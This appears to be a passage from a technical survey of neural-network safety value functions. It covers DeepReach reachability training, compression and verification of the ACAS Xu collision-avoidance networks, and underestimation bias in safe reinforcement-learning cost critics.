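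The equation depends on slopes, so the network must get these right as well as the values. Most networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their output consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its slope jumps from one piece to the next. DeepReach instead uses a sine function, whose slope is also a smooth wave. According to *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023), earlier experiments found that sine networks had about a tenth of the squared error of the alternatives, and that a ReLU network failed to learn the right values even with three state variables. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024), which applies DeepReach to a two-legged walker, gives the same reason for preferring sine.

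Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated DeepReach on a nine-variable problem of avoiding collisions among several vehicles and a ten-variable problem of driving through a narrow passage. They write that the computation required depends on the complexity of the boundary between safe and doomed states, not directly on the number of variables.

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that as the training loss goes to zero, so does the network's largest error over all states. In practice the loss never reaches zero, and because it is an average over states, the error can still be large in some states when the loss is small.

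For example, suppose a cart rolls at 1 m/s towards the start of a 100-metre track and cannot brake. Its margin is −1 on the first metre, rises steadily to +1 over the second, and stays at +1 on the rest. With 100 seconds remaining, the cart is certain to reach the first metre, so the true value is −1 everywhere. Suppose the network returns the present margin instead. On 99 of the 100 metres, the margin does not change as the cart rolls, so the network satisfies the equation exactly. On the second metre, the margin changes by 2 per second, so the residual is 2. The average residual over the track is only 0.02, but the network labels more than 98% of the track as safe when none of it is.

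The equation relates each state only to its immediate neighbours, so the effect of a failure on the value function has to pass through every state in between, and one badly fitted strip can block it. Training samples from the last 98 metres don't reveal this error. The largest residual would, but it is harder to find and minimise than the average residual.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal) reports two failures of this kind. On a simulated race car, DeepReach's values never moved away from the present margin, just as in the cart example. The other system was a drone that moves only vertically and must stay between a floor and a ceiling 3 metres apart. This problem is simple enough to solve on a grid, and DeepReach's mean squared error against the grid solution was 7.81, or a typical error of about 2.8. That is nearly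 the height of the room, and the network greatly overstated the safe set.

### Adding targets from simulated control

The remedy that Feng and colleagues propose is to give the network some approximately correct values to aim for. They obtain these from model predictive control (MPC), which chooses actions by simulating many possible control sequences and keeping the best:

1. Pick a random state and remaining time.
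2. Simulate 100 control sequences that vary randomly around the current best one, and keep the sequence with the highest worst margin. Repeat this ten times.
3. Record that worst margin as the target for the starting state. The later states on the same path provide further targets at no extra cost.
4. Train the network on these targets first, and then on the targets and the residual together while extending the remaining time.
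5. After every 0.2 seconds of added time, compute new targets, using the network's own values to stand for everything beyond the simulated stretch.
6. Finish with a round of training in which false-safe errors on the targets count 100 times as much.

For the drone, 300 starting states gave about 10,000 targets in roughly one second.

Apart from errors in the simulation, the first-round targets never overestimate the true value, because the simulated controls can achieve the recorded margin. Step 5 weakens this guarantee. If the network overestimates the value of the state at the end of the simulated stretch, that error carries over into the new targets. Refreshing the targets is still worthwhile, since without it the drone's squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.23.

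The next table gives the size of each method's safe set after a sampling-based correction. The correction raises the threshold for accepting a state until, with high confidence, at least 99.9% of the accepted states are safe. Sizes in the first three rows are percentages of the state space, and the size in the last row is a percentage of the true safe set. The hours are training times on one graphics card.

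| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | MPC targets alone | Both | Hours, DeepReach alone | Hours, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a thrust parameter | 0% | 0% | 24.6% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Race car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 38.2% | not tested | 97.1% | 1.3 | 2.8 |

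For the drone, the true safe set fills 26.2% of the state space, so the combined method recovered 94% of that set. Using the targets alone, even ten million of them, reduced the squared error to 0.41 but produced noisy values. The safety controller follows the slope of the value function, so this noise leads it to choose bad actions.

No reference solution exists for the quadrotor or the race car. The quadrotor's obstacle takes up 3.1% of its state space, so the true safe set can't exceed 96.9%, and the recovered 93.7% is at most 3.2 percentage points short. The race car has no such bound, and its result depended heavily on the amount of data. The method recovered 76% of the state space with 300,000 starting states, 53% with 210,000, and none with 150,000. Without the gradual extension of time, it recovered nothing for either system.

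The 40-variable system has a reference solution that can be computed on two-variable grids, because one "publisher" variable influences 39 "subscribers" that do not influence one another. Measured against that reference, the squared error was 11.27 for DeepReach alone and 0.0062 with MPC targets. This is good evidence that a large number of variables alone doesn't make the network inaccurate, but weaker evidence about systems in which all 40 variables interact. A problem's difficulty seems to matter more than its number of variables, since the seven-variable race car needed more training time than either larger system.

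The learned values worked well as a safety filter for the race car. Without the filter, a driving policy left the track in all 30 test runs, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it had no collisions in 25-second runs and covered 187 metres on average.

Results on a robot arm were more mixed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, trained a network of this type for a seven-joint arm with 14 state variables. The arm had weakened motors and had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle. They computed the training targets with a gradient-based solver. Because solvers handle sums better than minimums, they replaced the worst margin with a sum over time that penalises small margins very heavily. A planner then made plans covering a fraction of a second, each of which had to end in a state with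 a learned value of at least 0.05.

In simulation, 80% to 88% of runs with the learned value were free of collisions, depending on how far ahead the planner looked, compared with 53% to 84% without it. On the real arm, 8 of 10 runs were safe with the learned constraint in the planner, 3 of 10 without it, and 4 of 10 with the same learned value in a separate filter.

Errors in the learned value probably explain only some of the failures. In 72 of the 83 failed simulations, the arm was still inside the learned safe set when the planner first failed to satisfy the constraint on the learned value. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the learned function, which can vary too rapidly for the solver to find a solution. They also found that raising the threshold to compensate for errors can backfire, because a tighter constraint is harder for the solver to meet.

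### Penalising only the dangerous errors

DeepReach penalizes positive and negative values of the residual r = ∂V/∂τ − max over a of ∇V·f equally, but they have opposite effects on safety. In continuous time, the condition that Jang and Xiao train for becomes two inequalities, r ≤ 0 and V ≤ g, which together rule out false-safe states. Negative residuals only make the network's safety estimate more conservative.

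*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) builds this asymmetry into DeepReach. It defines the network's value as the margin minus τ times a positive number, so the value never exceeds the margin. The main training penalty applies only where r exceeds −ε, for a small positive ε, so that small fitting errors still leave r negative. A network that classified every state as unsafe would also satisfy this condition, so another penalty keeps at least one of the two inequalities close to equality.

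If training succeeded perfectly, the network's value would be at most ετ below the true value. With ε = 0.05 and one second remaining, this would add at most 0.05 of caution. If the network is imperfect but r ≤ δ everywhere, its value is at most δτ too high, which matches the CARe bound from the previous section.

Givens and colleagues compared ConDR with DeepReach and with MADR, which extends the MPC targets to problems with disturbances. MADR uses the current network to choose the disturbance in its simulations, so its targets can be too optimistic if that disturbance is not the worst possible one. This error does not arise in problems without disturbances. On four systems with 3 to 13 state variables, ConDR had the lowest share of false-safe states and the fewest collisions, and its filter intervened only slightly more often. Its unsafe sets were also smaller than those of the other methods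 at equal rates of false-safe errors, so its better results did not come merely from rejecting more states.

The one-sided penalty is still an average over samples. In the cart example, the residual on the second metre has the dangerous sign, but it would affect only 1% of the samples.

### Values computed from camera images

All these methods assume that the agent knows its state. A robot that relies on cameras must estimate its state from images, usually with a pretrained vision network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A safety critic then learns the value of each action in each latent state. However good the critic is, it gives an action the same value in any two physical situations that share a latent state.

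A single photograph, for instance, doesn't show speed. In the level-crossing example, a car 30 metres from the barrier has a safety value of 5 at 20 m/s and −9 at 25 m/s. If 80% of the cars in the training data drive at the lower speed and the rest at the higher, a critic that sees only the photograph minimises its squared error by predicting 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−9) = 2.2 for both. It then accepts every fast car, and neither a larger network nor a better safety equation can prevent this error.

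*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) measured how much worse a safety critic performs when it works from images instead of exact object positions. The critics were trained for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid objects named in a written instruction. One version received the positions of all objects from the simulator. The other received two camera views and the instruction, which a pretrained model turned into a latent state. Both used the 2019 equation and learned from exact margins, so the images affected only the critic's input. The table shows the percentage of 50 test scenes in which the arm hit a forbidden object.

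| Task and filter | No filter | Exact state | Camera images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a block, one filter per object | 76 | 48 | 56 |
| Moving a block, one filter for all objects | 76 | 46 | 46 |
| Wiping a table, one filter per object | 84 | 18 | 58 |
| Wiping a table, one filter for all objects | 84 | 48 | 72 |

The collisions in the "exact state" column come from the critic, the fallback policy and the filter's rules, since perception plays no part there. In the wiping task, switching to images raised the collision rate by 40 percentage points with separate filters and 24 with a shared one. In the block task, the differences are too small to mean much, because with 50 scenes each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. But with the shared filter, the task completion rate was only 40% with images, compared with 60% with the exact state.

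Tabbara and colleagues suspect that part of the loss comes from compressing the images by averaging the vision model's long sequence of vectors into one, which may discard information about where things are. Using a learned weighting instead of the average improved several results but needed much more memory. In a block-stacking task, the fallback policy sometimes moved the arm out of the camera's view, so the images no longer showed the state the critic had to evaluate.

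The margin also becomes uncertain if the robot has to recognise failures from images. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether a pictured scene violated a written constraint. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe scenes but only 56% of the failures. Several others labelled nearly every scene safe. A critic trained on such labels would rate many failures as safe, and later correcting its values against the same labels would not reveal the mistake.

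One way to improve the latent state is to add the missing information directly. The vision model in *CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) works from a single observation that does not explicitly encode how fast the parts of the robot are moving. *CrossSafe* therefore adds the measured position, orientation and velocity of every link of the arm, and lets the critic use the distance and direction from each link to the objects around it. The resulting filter reduced collisions even on a robot that was absent from its training data. However, these measurements cover only the robot's own motion, so the speed of a moving obstacle would still have to come from several consecutive images.

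## Compressing the value table of an aircraft collision avoidance system

The designers of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, computed the full table of values before looking for something smaller to replace it. They could therefore check the replacement against every entry. This is unusual, because designers usually turn to a neural network when they cannot compute the full table.

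Every second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, called "collisions" below, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The table holds a score for every advisory in every state, and the system picks the advisory with the highest score. The scores weigh the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts, so they are not safety values in the strict sense, and a score of zero does not mark the edge of the safe set. An error in a score matters mainly when it changes which advisory scores highest.

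### From hundreds of gigabytes to 2.4 megabytes

The state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Exact dynamic programming over these variables produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how it shrank:

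1. The designers removed grid points where the scores varied smoothly, which made the table 180 times smaller. The remaining 120 million states have five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up over 2 gigabytes.
2. Certified aircraft computers of the time needed something below about 120 megabytes.
3. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 2.4 megabytes.

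The 2-gigabyte table is the reference solution for all later comparisons, although it is itself an approximation of the larger table. These comparisons therefore cannot show any harm done by removing grid points from the larger table.

Simpler methods were less accurate than the network. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the same as the standard deviation of the scores, so it was hardly better than predicting the average score everywhere. A decision tree repeatedly splits the states by comparing one variable with a threshold, and stores the average scores of each final group. Trees did better than linear regression, but those of up to 100 megabytes had a typical error above 3 and changed the advisory in more than 6% of states. The network had a typical error of 0.92 and changed the advisory in 2.02% of states, which is still about 2.4 million states.

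### Keeping the best advisory in first place

Ordinary training minimises the squared error of the scores, which does not protect their order. In many states the two best advisories have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap them. In this invented example, both estimates are wrong by 0.15 on each advisory:

| Advisory | True score | Estimate A | Estimate B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak left | −1.0 | −1.15 | −0.85 |
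| Clear of conflict | −1.2 | −1.05 | −1.35 |

The squared errors are identical, but estimate A cancels a turn that the table would have advised, while estimate B keeps it.

Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the penalty when the network underestimates the value of the best advisory or overestimates the value of any other. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large as the multiplier for the others, because each state has one best advisory and four others. The network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories with the asymmetric loss, compared with 72–74% with the ordinary loss.

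The network predicts a score for every advisory, rather than only the best advisory, because the system uses the scores to choose. Its sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible states, weights each advisory's scores by the probability of each state, and picks the advisory with the highest average score.

The asymmetric loss helps preserve whichever advisory the table chooses. It penalises a missed alert no more than a needless one, unlike a loss that penalises false-safe errors more heavily. It also widens the gap between the best advisory and the second-best one, which later caused problems.

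### Simulated collision rates

In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the single large network had 1.27 collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. But it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

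They then ran 10 million encounters with an updated table and three successive versions of the small networks:

| Version | Collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updated table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Jump in the scores removed | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Also trained on adjusted advisories | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

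The first version had 25% more collisions than the table. Julian and colleagues traced its problems to two features of the training data:

- **A jump in the scores.** To stop alerts from ending too early, the table lowers the score of "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a turn and the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet. This penalty starts abruptly. The networks represented the jump badly, and fitting it made them less accurate elsewhere too. The remedy was to train without the penalty and add it afterwards with a formula.
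- **Adjustments after the table lookup.** The system changes some scores before it chooses. After a strong turn, for example, it lowers the scores of weak turns and "clear of conflict". These adjustments often failed to change the networks' choice, because the asymmetric loss had widened the gap they had to overcome. In the final version, training took the best advisory from the adjusted scores.

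The final networks and the table seem to be tied on collisions, although Julian and colleagues conclude that the networks outperform the table on everything except reversals. If every encounter counts equally, the rates correspond to 1,451 collisions for the networks and 1,472 for the table, a difference well within chance. The first version's excess of 374 collisions is too large to be due to chance.

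A network can perform better than the table it approximates because the table assigns each state the scores of the nearest grid point, while the network's scores vary smoothly between grid points. In one simulated encounter, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a collision.

### Working backwards from collisions

Simulations can miss rare failures, so researchers also tried to prove properties of the networks. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for such proofs and applied it to the 45 ACAS Xu networks. A typical property requires the system to advise a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These checks became a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 of them, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

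Each check covers a single advisory, but a collision results from a sequence of advisories and how the aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that nobody had proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting state.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this proof under favourable assumptions. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Their method starts from the collisions:

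1. **Round the state.** Before each network runs, round positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees.
2. **Divide up the failure set.** Split all collision states along the same boundaries. With the possible previous advisories and two kinds of vertical motion, this gives 1,267,200 pieces.
3. **Go back one second.** For each piece, compute the states from which the aircraft could have arrived. The turn rate is constant during each second, so this calculation is exact.
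4. **Ask whether the networks would have done it.** Run the networks on each rounded state in that set, and keep only the states where they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
5. **Repeat.** If no states remain, the piece is unreachable. If the search arrives at a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.
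6. **Replay the path without rounding.** If the original networks avoid the collision, halve one of the rounding steps and search again.

The search found collisions within about a minute, and the original networks had them too. Bak and Tran describe four cases, with speeds in feet per second:

| Own speed | Intruder speed | What the networks do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 1,113 | Advise a right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft still collide |
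| 114 | 1,100 | Turn the aircraft back into the intruder's path after it has already left it |
| 964 | 1,198 | Keep turning right for too long |
| 111 | 390 | Switch from a left turn to a right turn shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most troubling. From the published starting state, the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned, but with the system in use they came within 254 feet of each other.

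In the first case, the starting state was safe, but the networks chose the wrong turn. Under the same equations of motion, thirty seconds of strong left turn followed by straight flight would have kept the aircraft about 5,500 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, since the system reacted as early as it could, but the aircraft already had enough time to escape. The third case is much milder, as the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, only 1.5 feet inside the failure set.

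Random testing would have missed the more unusual cases. Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, again with perfect sensors. About 1,700 ended in a collision, and none involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second.

Bak and Tran also looked for conditions under which they could prove safety. The proof succeeded when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the search checked 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, it found one again. A second proof succeeded for a single pair of low speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. The proof for fast aircraft has three limits:

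- It covers the networks with rounded inputs, not the original ones.
- It checks the separation once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft can fly through the 500-foot circle between checks.
- The speeds correspond to about 590 to 710 knots. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots.

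The same speed limit excludes the first three collisions in the table, where the intruder flies at 650 knots or more. The fourth, at 231 knots, is well within the limit. Some of the random collisions are also within it, since 928 feet per second is 550 knots.

### Whether compression caused the collisions

Compression caused a collision only if the original table would have avoided it. Bak and Tran replayed the collisions on the unrounded networks but not on the table, so the cause remains unknown, although their paper's title suggests it was compression. Other researchers cannot easily replay the collisions on the table. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, report that the networks' developers could not give them the training data for regulatory reasons.

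The fourth collision is the most likely to have been caused by a compression error. The switch from left to right came as the intruder's direction crossed the point directly behind the aircraft, where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same physical situation, so a correct table should give them the same scores. But they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so the network can score them differently. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same jump of causing errors in their own networks, and propose using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead.

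However, the table also had collisions in simulation, at nearly the same rate as the final networks. Some of those came from sensor noise, but the table's design also allows some risk, because it balances avoiding collisions against limiting alerts. The table might well fail in some of Bak and Tran's cases. The simulation results cannot settle this, partly because the networks in the 10 million encounters had 45 neurons per layer, while those that Bak and Tran tested have 50.

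Someone with access to the table could settle this by replaying each encounter from the start, using the table instead of the networks to choose advisories. Comparing the two sets of advisories along the path flown with the networks would not be enough, because one different turn changes every later state.

A guaranteed bound on the compression error would also help, but existing methods only bound the difference between two networks, not between a network and the table. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, merge two networks into one that computes the difference between their outputs, then bound that difference over a whole range of inputs. They used this method to replace ACAS Xu networks with smaller ones during verification.

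### Bounding the probability of collision

The closest published comparison between a value table and the networks that approximate it uses VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises climbs and descents. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) computed an upper bound on the system's danger value under the networks' policy.

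They divided the states into cells and used a verification tool to find A(c), the set of advisories that the network could give anywhere in cell c. The bound then follows from a recursion that assumes the worst wherever the cell leaves room for doubt:

D(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ(a) of D(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ(a) contains every cell the aircraft could then reach. The first maximum covers uncertainty about the advisory, and the second covers uncertainty about where in the cell the aircraft started. The time to loss of separation falls by one every second, so the calculation for a forty-second encounter takes forty rounds.

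When the cells are too large, the bound is useless. In a test where the intruder always descended at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 1 on the collision probability. Katz and colleagues then split cells wherever the possible next cells had very different danger values, which raised the count to 8.9 million and lowered the bound to 0.0305. Splitting cells where different advisories led to different dangers lowered it only slightly more, to 0.0268, so most of the looseness had come from uncertainty about the aircraft's motion rather than about the network's advisories.

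The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The probability of collision is at most 0.0473 with forty seconds left and both aircraft in level flight, and at most 0.0605 over all starting states. These figures are much higher than the simulated rates for ACAS Xu because they describe the worst starting state rather than an average encounter. The pilot model is also pessimistic, since after a climb or descent advisory the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

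Katz and colleagues used the same model to compute the danger of the original table and found similar values, slightly below the networks' bound. The networks' true danger cannot exceed their bound, so compression seems to have added little risk here. The comparison does not prove this, because the table's values rely on interpolation between grid points. VerticalCAS also models simpler motion than ACAS Xu, so the result is weak evidence about the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

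*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a single-step property when its inputs are random. The analysis does not model the aircraft's motion through an encounter.

### Rounding the inputs and storing the errors

Bak and Tran took the idea of rounding from Jia and Rinard, who used it to check single advisories. If a network receives only inputs rounded to a fixed grid, it can encounter only finitely many, and a computer can try them all. For one pair of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, Jia and Rinard's grid has

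32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points

for distance, two angles and two speeds. Running a network with seven layers of 100 neurons on all of them took 0.87 seconds, after which any number of properties could be checked against the results. A conventional verifier needed 171 seconds for one property, which involves only 60 of the grid points. Enumeration is also immune to the rounding errors that can mislead such verifiers, because it runs the same program that the aircraft would use.

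Rounding turns the network back into a table with nearest-neighbour lookup, which removes the smooth behaviour between grid points that Julian and colleagues credit with preventing some collisions. Jia and Rinard consider this loss acceptable because the original table also used nearest-neighbour lookup and performed well in simulation.

Once the inputs are finite, a designer can also list every state in which the network disagrees with the table, and store the correct advisory for those states. Christensen and colleagues call this combination a safety net. The system looks for the state in a small table of errors, and runs the network only if the state is not there. They built safety nets for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart, HorizontalCAS:

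| System | States the networks get right | Networks | Stored errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HorizontalCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VerticalCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VerticalCAS networks have an error rate of 2%, and storing those errors takes over 150 times as much memory as the networks themselves. Much of this memory is overhead. Each error takes about 280 bytes, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format using 17 bytes per error would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

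A safety net resolves the question that Bak and Tran's collisions left open. It gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, so it cannot cause a collision that the table would avoid with the same rounding. But it also reproduces the table's mistakes, and the guarantee does not cover differences between rounding and other ways of interpolating the table.

For an earlier design, *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* avoided this last gap by proving agreement over whole boxes of states rather than at single points. According to Christensen and colleagues, the proof covered only fixed speeds and aircraft that had already lost vertical separation. Even with these limits, it required checking 304,000 boxes.

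### The current standard

The finished ACAS Xu differs from the prototype behind these networks. The industry body RTCA published its standard, DO-386, in December 2020 as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020). The standard is 1,935 pages long and includes a volume on the design of the algorithm. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), lists the standard under an order for detect-and-avoid equipment that it signed in February 2026. According to FAA records from June, work on a related system, ACAS Xr, was still under way.

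None of the proofs and bounds above covers the full system in that standard. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid as fine as the open-source one, extended to the full system's whole operating range, would have about 1.2 billion states for each combination, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS. They expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger than theirs, and present the sizes they report only as a demonstration of the method.

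Regulators are also not close to approving a neural network for this purpose. Researchers have fitted machine learning into existing approval processes only for less critical functions, such as recognising runway signs. The European regulator, EASA, has published guidance for more critical functions, but the latest version was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote. They argue that a safety net would meet several of the guidance's main requirements, because checking every grid point gives a complete list of the network's errors instead of a statistical estimate.

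## Errors in safety critics trained alongside a policy

Most safe reinforcement learning has neither a finished table to imitate, as the ACAS Xu networks did, nor a known equation to satisfy, as DeepReach does. Instead, a safety critic learns from the agent's own experience to predict the cost of each action, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to do well according to that critic. The critic's training data therefore change whenever the policy changes. Most of these critics estimate a summed cost, so an estimate that is too low makes an action look safer than it is. The policy drifts towards actions with underestimated costs, so even errors that average out to zero can make the agent less safe.

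### Early risk functions and danger classifiers

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, learned a danger value separately from the reward. They had in mind processes like a chemical plant that might explode. One could give explosions a large negative reward, but then nobody would know how probable an explosion is under the resulting policy. Their algorithm instead assigns a cost of 1 to an episode that ends in the failure set and 0 to any other. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of failure, and Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for every state and action, can estimate it. The algorithm maximises

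ξ × (expected reward) − (probability of failure)

and raises the weight ξ until the probability of failure exceeds a chosen limit. Geibel and Wysotzki used it to control a tank with random inflows.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, instead used a classifier that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. Their algorithm subtracts λ times the predicted probability from the reward. They had noticed that once a policy avoids a catastrophe, the network stops receiving examples of it and forgets it, and the agent eventually tries it again.

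They also proved that the method tolerates classification errors. A simplified version of the argument requires the predicted probability to be off by at most e in every state, not only on average. The penalised reward is then off by at most λe per step, and its discounted sum by at most λe/(1 − γ). A policy that is optimal under the wrong penalties therefore loses at most 2λe/(1 − γ) under the right ones, which is 2 for λ = 1, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. This limits the loss in reward minus penalties, so the policy can still be more dangerous if extra reward offsets the extra penalties.

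### Why the policy selects underestimates

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 1, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is correct on average, but a policy that minimizes estimated cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, and that estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low. The estimated cost of the chosen action is therefore about 0.85 on average, when its true cost is 1.

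The bias is largest when the actions have nearly equal costs. If one action has a cost of 1 and the other nine have a cost of 2, the policy almost always picks the lower-cost action, and the estimated cost of that action is right on average.

The bias also depends on the Lagrange multiplier λ, because a constrained policy maximises estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost. At λ = 0 the cost estimates don't affect the choice of action, so selection doesn't bias them. If the ten actions also have equal rewards, estimated with independent errors of the same size, the cost bias is 0.11 at λ = 1 and approaches 0.15 as λ grows. Violations raise λ, so selection makes the critic underestimate cost more as the agent becomes less safe.

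Bootstrapping, which means learning one estimate from another, carries the bias back to earlier steps. The critic's target for an action is its immediate cost plus γ times the estimated cost of the policy's next action. If that estimate is 0.154 too low and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.152 too low. One step earlier, the policy again selects the lowest of ten estimates, so the target there is 0.30 too low. After ten such steps the target is 1.46 too low, and the error approaches 15 as the number of steps grows.

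A common benchmark limit is a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step. At γ = 0.99 this is a discounted sum of 2.5, so a shortfall of 1.46 is more than half the limit. The example is extreme because it assumes ten equally costly actions in every state and new errors at every step. Real costs can't be negative, so a critic that outputs only non-negative values can at worst predict zero everywhere.

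An error in a cost estimate does more harm than the same error in a reward estimate. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates can be far off and still be useful if they rank the actions correctly. But the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 26, the limit is 25 and the estimate is 24, the algorithm lowers the penalty when it should raise it.

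Experience corrects some of these errors, but only after the agent acts on an underestimate, incurs the real cost and records it. The correction is slower in off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from older policies so that they need less new experience, because their critics must estimate the cost of the current policy's actions partly from what earlier policies did.

### Measured bias

Wu and colleagues measured the bias of the cost critic in SAC-Lag, an off-policy algorithm that adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. In both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy satisfied its constraint poorly.

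In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in two on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data collected by the current policy. Both algorithms' critics consistently underestimated the cost, in several environments and throughout training. The algorithms were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps each policy change small and tries to satisfy the constraint after every update, and PID Lagrangian, which adjusts the multiplier according to the size, history and trend of the violation. They averaged 1,000 episodes for each reference value, which makes it about three times as precise as an average of 100.

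Both papers plot the bias as curves without giving numbers, so its direction is clearer than its size. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports violation figures for the same two algorithms, trained with a cost limit of zero. In two difficult navigation tasks, CPO ended with average costs of 9.3 and 13 per episode, and PID Lagrangian with 17 and 23. These figures don't show how much of the cost was due to critic bias.

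Selection is probably not the only cause of the bias. A new network's outputs are usually close to zero and costs are positive, so a critic that has seen few costs will underestimate them even if no policy is optimised against it. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, observed underestimation early in training on navigation tasks and attribute it to the rarity of costs there. Comparing estimates with episode averages cannot separate the two causes, which matters because most remedies for selection don't help a critic that has never seen a cost.

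### Ensembles of critics

Wu and colleagues train several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights, and use

cost estimate = (mean of the critics) + k × (standard deviation of the critics)

The critics' estimates should differ most for actions with little data, so those actions get the largest increase. A simpler remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. The next table applies each remedy to the example with ten equally costly actions and gives the approximate average error in the estimate of the chosen action, first for critics with independent errors and then for critics that share half of their error variance.

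| Estimate | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One critic | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Higher of two critics | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Mean of four critics | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Mean of four, k = 1 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Mean of four, k = 2 | +0.04 | −0.03 |

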